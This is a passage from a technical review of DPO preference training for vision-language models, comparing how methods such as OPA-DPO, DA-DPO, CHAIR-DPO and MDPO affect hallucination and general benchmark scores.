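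OPA-DPO also moved the 7B model 0.371 from the original by the same measure, nearly ten times as far as plain DPO did. Most of that distance came from the fine-tuning, and the DPO step is anchored only to the fine-tuned model. If distance from the original model caused the loss of general ability, OPA-DPO should show large losses.

### General scores after on-policy training

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), a different group from the RLHF-V and RLAIF-V teams, tested on-policy data more directly in *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation*. Their method trains LLaVA-1.5 in two rounds. The first round uses reference answers from existing datasets as the chosen answers. In the second, the model writes five answers to each prompt, and a classifier picks one without hallucinations as chosen and one with hallucinations as rejected. The method discards prompts where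 all five answers contain hallucinations or none do.

To compare sources of chosen answers, they repeated the second round with the same rejected answers but again used the reference answers as the chosen ones. Hallucinations appeared in 24.3% of responses on Object HalBench, compared with 13.7% when the model had written both answers. The hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench was 48%, compared with 34%. Only the chosen answers differed, so this is a cleaner test than Online-DPO, but it also lacks general benchmark scores.

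Yu and colleagues also argue mathematically that off-policy training leaves a model's dominant hallucination in place. They prove that when a model is about to write a wrong word, a training step toward one correct word does not make any other correct word more likely than the wrong one. But the proof does not rule out that the correct word in the training data becomes more likely than the wrong one. The proof also does not depend on where the training answer came from, so their experiment is better evidence for on-policy data.

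General scores are available for finished methods. Yang and colleagues ran LLaVA-Bench on several models, and Yu and colleagues ran the English and Chinese versions of MMBench. The table gives the change from LLaVA-1.5-7B, which scored 83.0 on LLaVA-Bench, 64.4 on the English MMBench and 58.8 on the Chinese version.

| Method | Source of the chosen answers | LLaVA-Bench | MMBench, English | MMBench, Chinese |
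|---|---|---|---|---|
| HA-DPO | GPT-4's corrections, rewritten | −1.6 | +0.2 | 0.0 |
| POVID | LLaVA's training data | +1.3 | +0.1 | +2.1 |
| RLAIF-V | the model itself | +0.5 | −1.5 | −0.9 |
| OPA-DPO | reference answers and GPT-4V's corrections, after fine-tuning on both | +0.2 | +1.4 | −0.3 |
| Yu and colleagues' method | references, then the model itself | – | +1.1 | +0.6 |

None of these changes is large enough to distinguish from chance using the totals alone. RLAIF-V, whose pairs contain only the model's own answers, is the only method that lost points on both versions of MMBench. HA-DPO and POVID, whose chosen answers came from other sources, lost no points on either version. These results do not show that on-policy data protects general scores on LLaVA-1.5.

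These results do count against the idea that distance from the starting model is harmful in itself, since OPA-DPO moved the model far but lowered its scores only slightly. The 13B results are similar. OPA-DPO raised the LLaVA-Bench score by 2.6 points and lowered the score on each version of MMBench by less than a point. On the newer Qwen3-VL, OPA-DPO raised the MMStar score and MDPO lowered it, but the two methods differ in more than the source of their answers.

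HA-DPO's developers found that LLaVA-1.5 lost 50 points on MME after the training. HA-DPO's unchanged MMBench score makes a broad loss of visual understanding less likely, though MMBench has no counterpart to MME's small arithmetic, translation and code subtasks.

LLaVA-RLHF, which appears in both groups' comparisons, scores 51.4 on English MMBench, 13 points below LLaVA-1.5's 64.4. Sun and colleagues started from the original LLaVA, a weaker model than LLaVA-1.5, so the gap is not an alignment tax.

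### Differences in style

A correct answer from another source can still be unsuitable for preference training because of its style. Zhao and colleagues had this problem while developing HA-DPO. In their first version, the rejected answers were the model's own descriptions and the chosen ones were GPT-4's corrections. The two differed in style, so DPO could separate them by style alone.

As training went on, the model began to repeat the same word or sentence and could no longer answer questions. Zhao and colleagues measured this repetition in MiniGPT-4 as the share of four-word sequences in its descriptions that were not repeats. The share was 98.0% for the original model and 25.9% after training with β at 0.1. It was 90.0% when GPT-4 first rewrote both answers in each pair in its own style. The gap between training with and without the rewriting narrowed at higher values of β.

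Zhao and colleagues base their explanation on the same gradient as Yang and colleagues, but they focus on the bracket after the weight. This bracket is the direction that makes the chosen answer more likely minus the direction that makes the rejected answer more likely. The two directions largely cancel when the answers share most of their wording, leaving mainly the effect of the words that differ. When the styles differ, little cancels, and Zhao and colleagues argue that the large remainder dominates the update despite the weight. They also recorded the gradients during training and found that they were much smoother when the styles matched.

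When the answers come from outside the model, Yang and colleagues expect the weight to vanish before the model learns anything, while Zhao and colleagues expect large, unstable updates. Both could be right under different settings. Zhao and colleagues trained MiniGPT-4 with a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, a hundred times the rate that Yang and colleagues used for DPO. Such large steps could change the model substantially before the weight shrinks, though neither group tested this.

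The loss function, as well as style, can cause repetition. When Yang and colleagues removed the image comparison from OPA-DPO's loss, 15.7% of the 7B model's AMBER descriptions ended in endless repetition, compared with 0.6% for the full method. When they gave that comparison five times its normal weight, the rate was 20.8%.

Style control is probably necessary for some training setups, but its effect on general scores is unknown. Zhao and colleagues ran the comparison only on MiniGPT-4, a model from 2023, and did not report MME for the version with mismatched styles. A model that can only repeat itself would do badly on LLaVA-Bench, but a milder mismatch might change the length and tone of answers without visible collapse. Rejected answers made by corrupting the chosen answer keep most of its wording, so a style mismatch is unlikely to explain why training on them lowered MM-Vet scores.

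### Short questions among the pairs

If training on long descriptions makes a model's short answers worse, adding short questions to the preference pairs might prevent this. Existing results offer little support for the idea, but they come from experiments that were not designed to test it.

About 10,000 of HA-DPO's 16,000 preference pairs were questions rather than descriptions, but LLaVA-1.5's MME score still fell. GPT-4 had derived these questions from the descriptions, and they did not necessarily ask for a yes or no, as MME does. VLFeedback draws its prompts from nine datasets, yet training on the full set lowered both GQA and TextVQA scores. Sun and colleagues' full method, which included short questions, recovered most of an MMBench loss, but its other changes may have contributed.

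A direct test of the effect of short questions would train two copies of a model on the same number of preference pairs, one with only descriptions and the other with some descriptions replaced by short questions, and compare their scores on MME or MMBench. HA-DPO, VLFeedback and LLaVA-RLHF each changed the mix of descriptions and questions along with something else, so their results don't isolate that effect.

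## Experiments that vary the strength of training

The same preference pairs can change a model slightly or drastically, depending on β, the learning rate, the number of updates and how much of the model the training can alter. Qiu and colleagues found some of the largest drops in general benchmark scores in models trained on 180,000 pairs, and they reversed part of the drop by giving each pair its own β.

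### How β limits the change

The DPO gradient gives each pair a weight of σ(−βm), where m is the gap between Δ(y_w) and Δ(y_l). When m reaches 10, the ratio of the chosen answer's probability to the rejected answer's has grown by a factor of about 22,000. If the rejected answer's probability stays the same, a 100-token chosen answer reaches this gap when the probability of each token rises by about 10%. With β at 0.1, the pair's weight is then σ(−1), or about 0.27, which is still more than half of its initial 0.5. With β at 0.5, the weight is σ(−5), or about 0.007, so the pair contributes almost nothing to the gradient.

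A higher β strengthens the training at first, because β also multiplies the whole gradient. A pair has more effect at β = 0.5 than at β = 0.1 until the gap reaches about 5. Above that it has less, and at a gap of 10 it has about an eighth of the effect it would have at β = 0.1.

β is not a hard limit on KL divergence, because the weight never reaches zero and the loss covers only the answers in the pairs. In a single pass over the data, the model also meets each pair only once. A new pair has a weight below 0.5 only if earlier pairs have already widened its gap, so a large dataset can keep moving the model even when β is high.

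The same β also allows different amounts of change in different kinds of pairs, because the gap is a sum over tokens. With β at 0.1, a pair has little further effect once the gap reaches about 22. To reach that gap with 100 tokens contributing equally, the probability of each token has to change by a factor of only about 1.25. If the answers differ in just five tokens, as they might when one answer is a lightly corrupted copy of the other, the probability of each has to change by a factor of about 80.

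The learning rate sets the size of each update, and the number of passes over the data and the batch size set the number of updates. Many groups also train only a LoRA adapter. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and adds to each weight matrix the product of two thin trainable matrices. The width of these matrices, called the rank, limits how complex the change can be, and a separate scaling factor affects its size.

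### Plain DPO on 180,000 pairs

The 180,000 pairs form a dataset called BPO. Qiu and colleagues tested plain DPO on these pairs with three models and compared it with their own method, DA-DPO:

| Model | Training | GQA | SEED-Bench | MME perception | MME cognition | LLaVA-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | none | 62.0 | 66.1 | 1,510.7 | 307.5 | 63.8 |
| | plain DPO | 45.3 | 57.8 | 1,409.4 | 315.0 | 70.5 |
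| | DA-DPO | 59.8 | 64.8 | 1,406.6 | 323.2 | 75.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | none | 63.0 | 67.5 | 1,496.7 | 308.9 | 71.2 |
| | plain DPO | 60.9 | 53.5 | 1,450.6 | 276.4 | 74.1 |
| | DA-DPO | 61.5 | 61.4 | 1,474.2 | 276.4 | 74.5 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | none | 59.6 | 75.8 | 1,580.4 | 406.4 | 80.0 |
| | plain DPO | 55.0 | 73.7 | 1,545.4 | 364.6 | 72.9 |
| | DA-DPO | 59.2 | 75.6 | 1,551.4 | 381.8 | 73.7 |

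With plain DPO, LLaVA-1.5-7B lost 16.7 points on GQA, 8.3 on SEED-Bench and 101 on MME perception, while its LLaVA-Bench score rose by 6.7. These three losses are too large to be explained by the choice of test questions. The 13B model lost only 2.1 points on GQA but 14.0 on SEED-Bench, so which of these two scores falls more can depend on the size of the model.

LLaVA-OneVision, the newest of the three models, lost points on all five scores. Its losses on GQA and SEED-Bench were smaller than the older models' largest losses, but Qiu and colleagues also trained it differently. They updated all of its weights at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, whereas they trained LLaVA-1.5 with a LoRA adapter at a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶.

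These losses did not always come with a large reduction in hallucination. The share of AMBER descriptions with a hallucination fell only from 36.4% to 35.7% in the 7B model, and it rose from 33.9% to 45.7% in the 13B model. The 13B model's descriptions also covered more of the objects in each image (61.9%, up from 52.4%), and fuller descriptions leave more room for errors. Both models did improve on Object HalBench.

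For the 7B plain DPO model, Qiu and colleagues used the weights released with BPO instead of training their own, and tested them alongside their own models. The drop in scores from the model before DPO to the released one is therefore a fair before-and-after measurement, but the difference between the released model and DA-DPO could come from any difference in how they were trained.

Qiu and colleagues also trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on two sets of about 10,000 pairs, a sample of VLFeedback and the human comparisons that Sun and colleagues collected for LLaVA-RLHF.

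| Pairs | Training | GQA | SEED-Bench | MME perception | MME cognition | LLaVA-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 62.0 | 66.1 | 1,510.7 | 307.5 | 63.8 |
| VLFeedback | plain DPO | 59.8 | 63.5 | 1,368.5 | 294.2 | 72.1 |
| | DA-DPO | 60.3 | 65.0 | 1,422.7 | 297.1 | 73.0 |
| LLaVA-RLHF | plain DPO | 60.7 | 64.5 | 1,415.9 | 343.9 | 68.7 |
| | DA-DPO | 60.9 | 64.8 | 1,464.1 | 301.4 | 71.3 |

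With plain DPO, GQA and SEED-Bench scores fell by 1.3 to 2.6 points, much less than with BPO. However, MME perception fell by 142 points with VLFeedback and 95 with LLaVA-RLHF, about as much as it did with 18 times as many pairs. Training on fewer pairs therefore did not reduce the loss on every general benchmark.

### Raising β on easy pairs

DA-DPO stands for difficulty-aware DPO. Qiu and colleagues believe that plain DPO concentrates on pairs that are easy to tell apart and learns too little from the subtle ones. They estimate how easy each pair is in four steps:

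1. CLIP, a model that measures how well a text matches an image, scores both answers. A large lead for the chosen answer suggests an easy pair.
2. LLaVA-1.5-7B computes the log-probability of each answer, and the difference gives a second estimate.
3. A formula converts each estimate to a value between 0 and 1 according to where it falls in the dataset.
4. The method averages the two values, giving more weight to the model that more often prefers the chosen answer.

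In BPO, a CLIP model and LLaVA were good at different kinds of pairs. The CLIP model preferred the chosen answer in 89% of the caption pairs but only 59% of the question-answering pairs. LLaVA preferred it in 85% of the question-answering pairs but only 51% of the caption pairs, which is no better than guessing.

DA-DPO then adds 1 to the average and multiplies β by the result. With a base β of 0.2, the adjusted value ranges from 0.2 for the hardest pairs to 0.4 for the easiest. An easy pair affects training more than a hard one at first, but less once its gap exceeds about 4.4.

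On LLaVA-1.5-7B, DA-DPO brought GQA and SEED-Bench to within about two points of their original scores. MME perception did not recover, scoring 1,406.6 compared with 1,409.4 under plain DPO and 1,510.7 before training. The 13B model regained 7.9 of the 14 points it had lost on SEED-Bench under plain DPO, but none of its loss on MME cognition. LLaVA-OneVision recovered almost fully on GQA and SEED-Bench but stayed 6.3 points below its original LLaVA-Bench score.

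Most of the apparent recovery on GQA probably has little to do with DA-DPO's difficulty-aware training. The very low score of 45.3 came from the released model. When Qiu and colleagues trained the 7B model with plain DPO themselves, at β values of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, it scored between 56.8 and 58.9, only slightly below DA-DPO's 59.8.

The evidence for an effect on SEED-Bench is stronger. Qiu and colleagues trained 13 versions of the 7B model with DA-DPO on BPO pairs, changing the models that score the pairs, how the method combines their scores, or β. Eleven scored between 62.2 and 65.5, and the other two scored 56.2 and 58.4. The seven plain DPO models in the paper, including the released one, scored between 47.9 and 57.8.

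Varying β between pairs seems to help DA-DPO beyond any effect of raising the average β from 0.2 to about 0.3. Plain DPO with β set to 0.3 scored 54.7 on SEED-Bench, ten points below DA-DPO, though this comparison uses only one run of each method.

Qiu and colleagues also tried removing the easiest pairs and training on the rest with plain DPO:

| Pairs removed | GQA | SEED-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| easiest 10% | 53.4 | 50.3 |
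| easiest 25% | 53.3 | 51.1 |
| easiest 50% | 56.3 | 52.2 |

All three models did worse than DA-DPO on both benchmarks. Qiu and colleagues conclude that filtering discards useful data along with the uninformative pairs. They compare the filtered runs with the released model, which makes filtering appear to help GQA and hurt SEED-Bench. If the filtered runs used the paper's usual β of 0.2, the better comparison is the paper's plain DPO run at that setting, which scored 58.5 on GQA and 47.9 on SEED-Bench. Compared with that run, filtering lowered the GQA score and slightly raised the SEED-Bench score. Removing half of the pairs also halves the length of training. Qiu and colleagues did not test removing a random half, so the effect of choosing which pairs to remove can't be separated from the effect of shorter training.

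Qiu and colleagues call the underlying problem overfitting. They held a tenth of the pairs out of training and measured the model's implicit reward for the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. This reward rose faster for easy pairs than for hard ones, and DA-DPO narrowed the difference. The result shows uneven learning, but overfitting usually means that a model gets worse on data it has not seen, and here the rewards on unseen easy pairs kept improving. A more direct test would train on easy and hard pairs separately. Qiu and colleagues did this by training on each of four quarters of the data, but they reported only hallucination scores.

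An earlier method, *DAMA* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), also gives easy pairs a higher β. It splits each answer into short statements and uses CLIP to compare them with the image. It then divides each pair's score by a value based on the dataset average, so the typical β stays close to its original setting, unlike in DA-DPO. DAMA also raises β for a whole batch when the model already separates its answers unusually well. Lu and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 on 22,000 pairs and report better results on general tasks and less hallucination.

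### Changing β for all pairs

Qiu and colleagues varied the base β for both methods on LLaVA-1.5-7B:

| β | Plain DPO: SEED-Bench | Plain DPO: MME perception | DA-DPO: SEED-Bench | DA-DPO: MME perception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 57.7 | 1,409.4 | 64.2 | 1,398.2 |
| 0.2 | 47.9 | 1,369.1 | 64.8 | 1,406.6 |
| 0.3 | 54.7 | 1,387.1 | 58.4 | 1,414.2 |
| 0.4 | 55.4 | 1,402.4 | 62.2 | 1,378.2 |

The plain DPO scores at a β of 0.1 match those of the released model, so the step from 0.1 to 0.2 changes the training run as well as β. This may explain why the SEED-Bench score drops sharply at that step. In the other three rows, plain DPO's SEED-Bench and MME perception scores both rise with β, as expected if a higher β protects general ability. The DA-DPO scores show no such trend. Even at a β of 0.4, plain DPO scored more than ten points below the original model's 66.1 on SEED-Bench and more than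 100 points below the original model on MME perception.

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization* (Compagnoni, Caffagni et al., 2025) reports a more consistent test. In its method, CHAIR-DPO, the model writes two answers to the same prompt and an object detector lists what is in the image. The chosen answer is the one with the smaller share of mentioned objects missing from the list. Training used 70,000 such pairs for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 77,000 for LLaVA-MORE-8B, a similar model with a newer language model.

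| Model | β | MME perception | MME cognition | SEED-Bench (images) | MMMU | AI2D | AMBER descriptions with a hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | no training | 1,474.3 | 314.6 | 66.8 | 34.2 | 56.4 | 35.0% |
| | 0.5 | 1,520.9 | 372.9 | 66.4 | 34.9 | 55.0 | 18.4% |
| | 0.3 | 1,525.9 | 372.9 | 66.3 | 35.0 | 54.8 | 16.2% |
| | 0.2 | 1,518.8 | 375.0 | 66.2 | 35.2 | 54.7 | 14.7% |
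| LLaVA-MORE 8B | no training | 1,531.5 | 353.3 | 69.8 | 39.4 | 61.8 | 38.4% |
| | 0.5 | 1,417.3 | 327.5 | 69.5 | 37.1 | 59.3 | 17.1% |
| | 0.3 | 1,414.0 | 340.7 | 69.5 | 36.1 | 58.9 | 14.7% |
| | 0.2 | 1,412.6 | 335.4 | 69.5 | 36.8 | 59.0 | 14.2% |

General scores barely changed with β. Within each model, scores at the three β settings differed by at most seven points on MME perception, 0.2 on SEED-Bench and 0.4 on AI2D. Hallucination varied more and was lowest at β = 0.2.

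The change in scores differed much more between the two models than between values of β. LLaVA-1.5 gained 44 to 52 points on MME perception, while LLaVA-MORE lost 114 to 119, with almost all of that loss already present at β = 0.5. Compagnoni and colleagues consider LLaVA-MORE's losses acceptable given how much less it hallucinated.

They credit the KL regularization and LoRA with preventing a more serious loss of knowledge. Their sweep gives little support for the role of KL regularization, since weakening it from 0.5 to 0.2 made almost no difference. They did not test the role of LoRA by training without it. LLaVA-MORE's larger losses could come from the model itself or from having four times as many updates. They used the same learning rate for both models but a batch size of 64 for LLaVA-1.5 and 16 for LLaVA-MORE, so one pass over the data takes about 1,100 updates for LLaVA-1.5 and 4,800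 for LLaVA-MORE.

Zhao and colleagues, who developed HA-DPO, ran a sweep in 2023 but included no general benchmark. They trained MiniGPT-4 with six values of β and measured the share of sentences with a hallucination, along with the share of four-word sequences that were not repeats:

| β | Sentences with a hallucination | Four-word sequences that are not repeats |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 57.2% | 87.9% |
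| 0.4 | 55.8% | 90.0% |
| 0.5 | 52.3% | 91.8% |
| 0.6 | 51.4% | 93.1% |
| 0.8 | 52.3% | 91.8% |
| 1.0 | 56.7% | 94.6% |

Hallucination was lowest at β = 0.6. Zhao and colleagues explain that a low β makes training unstable, while a high β keeps the model from learning the difference between the answers. The rows for 0.5 and 0.8 are identical in every measurement the paper reports, which suggests a copying error. The main experiments used 0.1, which is below the range of the sweep, so the sweep cannot show whether a different β would have prevented LLaVA-1.5's loss on MME.

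In reinforcement learning, β multiplies an explicit KL penalty on answers the model has just generated, so it restrains the model more directly than in DPO. Amirloo and colleagues note in a footnote that models trained this way with a higher β received less reward but did better on the benchmarks. They give no scores for the individual settings, and their benchmarks include hallucination tests, so this is only weak evidence about general ability.

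Changing the loss can also limit the gap. IPO does this, and SLiC, a related loss, stops widening the gap once it reaches a set margin. When Amirloo and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.6-7B on POVID pairs, DPO lowered the LLaVA-Bench score from 80.9 to 78.6, while IPO raised it to 82.3 and SLiC to 82.0. On MM-Vet, SLiC scored 41.5, closer to DPO than to IPO. The differences are small, and each reported result followed a search over settings.

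### Why β is not comparable across papers

Papers that used different values of β differ too much in their other settings to be compared. These settings vary even among three methods that all set β to 0.1. Wang and colleagues, who developed MDPO, made three passes over 10,000 pairs in batches of 32. *Mitigating Hallucination in Multimodal Large Language Model via Hallucination-targeted Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes two passes over about 22,000 pairs in batches of 64, after which the MM-Vet score rose slightly. Zhao and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 for one pass over 16,000 pairs, and they trained MiniGPT-4 with the same β but a learning rate 50 times as high.

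Two runs with the same β can also have very different results. Qiu and colleagues and Compagnoni and colleagues both trained LLaVA-1.5-7B with a β of 0.2, a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶ and a LoRA adapter. The SEED-Bench image score fell from 66.1 to 47.9 in Qiu and colleagues' plain DPO run and from 66.8 to 66.2 in Compagnoni and colleagues' run. The first group used 180,000 pairs, with rejected answers produced by weakening the image or inserting errors, while the second used 70,000 pairs in which the model had written both answers. The first group's adapter had a rank of 32 and the second's a rank of 128, and with the usual LoRA scaling, their settings multiply the adapter's output by 8 and 2, respectively. Any of these differences could have contributed to the gap of almost 18 points between the two drops in score.

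### Adding a supervised loss

Developers can also try to preserve general ability by continuing ordinary supervised training alongside DPO. Zhao and colleagues did this for MiniGPT-4 with the combined loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}} = -\sum_{(x,\,y)\,\in\,\mathcal{D}_{\text{sft}}} \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Here 𝒟_sft is data from the model's earlier instruction tuning, and λ sets the weight of the added term. The term falls as the model assigns more probability to the answers in that data. Unlike DPO, the term acts on prompts outside the preference pairs, so it could help preserve short answers if the instruction data contain them. Zhao and colleagues set λ to 0.5 for MiniGPT-4 and to 0 for InstructBLIP and LLaVA-1.5. The three models also differed in other ways, so MiniGPT-4's large gain on MME is not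 evidence that the added term works.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024; a different group from the MDPO team) developed mixed preference optimization (MPO) in *Enhancing the Reasoning Ability of Multimodal Large Language Models*. They had noticed that models trained with DPO alone on large datasets could become repetitive and fail to give sensible reasoning. MPO's loss is a weighted sum of three parts. The first is the DPO loss. The second trains the model to classify each answer separately, the chosen one as good and the rejected one as bad. The third is a supervised loss on the chosen answer, added because the DPO loss can fall even while that answer becomes less likely. This supervised loss covers only prompts in the preference data, so it protects other kinds of answers less directly than Zhao and colleagues' term does.

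MPO raised InternVL2-8B's score on MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning with images, from 58.3 to 67.0. Most of the MMPR pairs used for training were reasoning problems with known answers, so much of the gain may come from practice on similar problems. When another group later trained Qwen2-VL-7B on MMPR with plain DPO, the model's MMStar score fell by 2.2 points. The terms that MPO adds to the DPO loss might explain its better result, but the two experiments also used different models and benchmarks.

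Kim and colleagues' comparison of medical models isolates the effect of the supervised term better, because it tests two DPO variants, each with and without the term. Adding the term improved five of the eight scores and lowered three. In LLaVA-Med, for example, it reduced the loss of completeness in X-ray reports when GPT-4o had made the rejected answers by inserting errors, but it turned a gain in completeness into a loss when the model had written the rejected answers from a noisy image.

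## Why training on descriptions can change short answers

A higher β, different pairs or an added supervised loss protected general scores in some experiments and did little in others. Which of these should help depends on why the scores fall. There are at least five possible explanations, and they predict different losses:

| Explanation | Scores that should fall | Evidence from general benchmarks |
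|---|---|---|
| The model learns from the wording of the answers and ignores the image | MMStar and other tests that require the image | indirect, from a test with captions |
| The chosen answers become less likely | hard to predict | one direct comparison, on MMBench |
| The model stops giving short answers in the expected form | GQA and TextVQA, to a lesser extent MME | inferred from the pattern of scores |
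| The model becomes more cautious | MM-Vet, LLaVA-Bench, questions with the answer yes | direct only for methods that leave the weights unchanged |
| Training changes the final answer more than the reasoning before it | tests that take several steps | scores for whole methods only |

### Learning from the text alone

Both answers in a DPO pair come with the same image. The log-probability of an answer y, given an image m and a question q, has two parts:

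$$\log \pi(y \mid m, q) = \log \pi(y \mid q) + \log \frac{\pi(y \mid m, q)}{\pi(y \mid q)}$$

The first part depends only on the text. The second part is what the image adds, and Feng and colleagues use it to measure the image's influence. The DPO loss depends only on the sum of the two parts, so a model can reduce the loss by learning which kind of wording is preferred. Amirloo and colleagues' reward models seem to have done this when they learned to recognize edited answers.

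Wang and colleagues, who developed MDPO, tested whether DPO needs the images. They trained Bunny, a 3B model, on 10,000 pairs, then again with every image removed. On MMHal-Bench, the version trained without images did as well as the one trained with them, or slightly better. They concluded that DPO can teach "unconditional preference", a preference that does not depend on the image.

This evidence is weaker than it seems because ordinary DPO raised Bunny's score only from 2.11 to 2.28 out of 6, on a test with 96 questions. If the scores of individual answers have a standard deviation of about two points, the standard error is about 0.2, so the whole gain could be due to chance. The experiment suggests that the images contributed little to the training, but not that the trained model ignores images when it answers questions.

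MDPO adds a comparison that wording cannot settle, because the answer stays the same and only the image changes:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CoPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w, m_w) - \Delta(y_w, m_l)]\big)$$

Δ(y_w, m) is the change in the log-probability of the chosen answer y_w, given image m, since training began. The original image is m_w, and m_l is a random crop covering less than 20% of it. The crop resembles the original but lacks much of what the answer describes. When Wang and colleagues used an unrelated image instead, 40.7% of Bunny's Object HalBench responses contained a hallucination, compared with 27.0% with the crop. They suggest that unrelated images are too easy to tell apart from the original.

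If the losses came mainly from neglect of the image, this term should protect MMStar scores, but the results conflict. Feng and colleagues' method, which also compares images, raised LLaVA-1.5's MMStar score, but MDPO later lowered the MMStar scores of two Qwen3-VL models. Neither experiment isolated the effect of the image comparison on MMStar.

Ko, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Context Blindness in DPO*, ran a cleaner comparison, but with captions. Their prompts contained an image and a helpful description of it. They measured how much the model's preference for the chosen answer weakened when they removed the description but kept the image. The size of this drop hardly changed after DPO. Their method, C²-DPO, adds a term that rewards a stronger preference when the description is present.

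The added term reduced hallucination but had almost no effect on general scores. LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 33.4 on MM-Vet and 58.2% on TextVQA with or without the term, and its scores on ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, differed by 0.1 points. Insensitivity to captions therefore did not lower these scores, but insensitivity to the image still could, since a model can safely ignore a caption that repeats information in the image.

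A more direct test would run MMStar with and without the images, both before and after preference training. If training had made the model rely less on the images, removing them would lower its score by less after training than before.

### When the chosen answer becomes less likely

The DPO loss can improve while both answers lose probability. Suppose the question is how many mugs are on a table, the chosen answer is "one" and the rejected answer is "two":

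| Answer | Probability before | Probability after | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| "one" (chosen) | 60% | 30% | −0.69 |
| "two" (rejected) | 30% | 3% | −2.30 |
| anything else | 10% | 67% | |

The gap between the two Δ values is 1.61, so with β at 0.1, the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.616, even though the model is now half as likely to give the right answer. The loss does not depend on which other answers gain the lost probability.

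In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement, which they define as the chosen answers having a lower average log-probability after training than before, even though the loss has improved. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) lists 11 studies that describe DPO reducing the probability of both the chosen and rejected answers.

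Razin and colleagues produced the effect in text-only models with a single prompt and one-word answers. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" over "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as little as 0.03. Much of the lost probability went to variants such as lowercase "yes", which is harmless unless a benchmark requires answers in an exact form. When they trained the model to prefer "Sure" over "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, and words such as "No" and "Never" became more likely.

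Their theory predicts that the chosen answer loses more probability when the two answers are more alike inside the model. They measure this with a score:

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \lVert H_w \rVert^2$$

H_w is the sum of the internal vectors the model uses to predict each token of the chosen answer, and H_l is the same sum for the rejected answer. A higher score means greater similarity. When Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs with the highest scores prevented the drop, and worked better than adding a supervised loss.

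By this account, corrupted rejected answers should be especially risky because they repeat most of the chosen answer. In the pair about the breakfast table, the rejected answer correctly mentions a grey cat after the invented jar of jam. DPO makes those correct words less likely too, which can also make them less likely in the chosen answer. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes a similar problem in text-only models, whose accuracy can fall if the answers differ by only a few edits. According to *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026), several groups have found that DPO weakens mathematics and reasoning in such models.

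Corrupted answers clearly lowered MM-Vet scores in some of Amirloo and colleagues' experiments on vision-language models but barely lowered them in others.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made the only direct comparison on a general benchmark, in *ACPO*. They trained InternVL3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters on about 320,000 pairs and tracked the reward, which is β times Δ. Under plain DPO, the reward for chosen answers rose at first, declined after about 1,000 steps and ended near +2, while the reward for rejected answers fell to −25.

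Huang and colleagues call this likelihood displacement, but it does not meet Razin and colleagues' definition. With β at 0.1, a reward of +2 means that Δ is about +20, so the chosen answers were still more likely than before training. Their likelihood had fallen during DPO, but by less than it had risen earlier.

ACPO limits this decline by multiplying the rejected answer's reward by a coefficient that shrinks once the gap reaches a target, which depends on the answers' length. With ACPO, the chosen reward stayed near +10. ACPO with the coefficient fixed at 1 is the same as plain DPO, so the two can be compared directly. The POPE score was 86.9 with plain DPO and 89.2 with ACPO, but MMBench was 83.0% with both.

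Keeping the probability of the chosen answers high therefore helped on a hallucination test and made no difference on MMBench. This may not hold for training on descriptions alone, because Huang and colleagues' preference pairs included multiple-choice questions and exercises in following a required format.

MDPO addresses the same problem with a reward anchor:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AncPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,\Delta(y_w, m_w) - \delta\big)$$

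The full MDPO loss is the sum of the DPO loss, the image comparison and this anchor. Wang and colleagues set δ to 0, and *Hallucination Reduction for LLM-Based Audio Understanding via Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) keeps that value for models that process sound. The anchor loss rises whenever the chosen answer becomes less likely than under the reference model.

The anchor only discourages the chosen answer's reward from falling, although Wang and colleagues describe it as forcing that reward to be positive. In the example with the mugs, the anchor loss rises by 0.035 while the DPO loss falls by 0.077, so their sum still falls. On Bunny, adding the anchor alone to DPO raised the MMHal-Bench score only from 2.28 to 2.36. Wang and colleagues did not test the anchor's effect on general benchmarks.

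### Right answers in the wrong form

A model's score can also drop when its knowledge hasn't changed. If a GQA question is "Which animal is on the chair?" and the reference answer is "cat", the answer "The animal on the chair is a cat." is scored as wrong under exact matching.

Liu and colleagues attribute InstructBLIP's overly short answers partly to training prompts that did not specify a format. Training on long descriptions could instead make LLaVA-1.5's answers too long by weakening its response to the instruction to answer with a single word or phrase.

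GQA scores should then fall, while scores on LLaVA-Bench, which rewards full answers, should hold steady or rise. MME scores should fall less than GQA scores, because MME counts "Yes, there is a dog" as correct since it begins with yes. Multiple-choice scores should not fall if the researchers compare the options' probabilities, as SEED-Bench's developers did, or use a language model to match free-text answers to options.

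Several results fit this explanation. Qiu and colleagues found that plain DPO on 180,000 pairs lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's GQA score by more than a quarter but its MME perception score by only 7%, while raising its LLaVA-Bench score and its coverage of objects. Amirloo and colleagues' model trained on all of VLFeedback lost points on GQA and TextVQA but gained almost ten on LLaVA-Bench.

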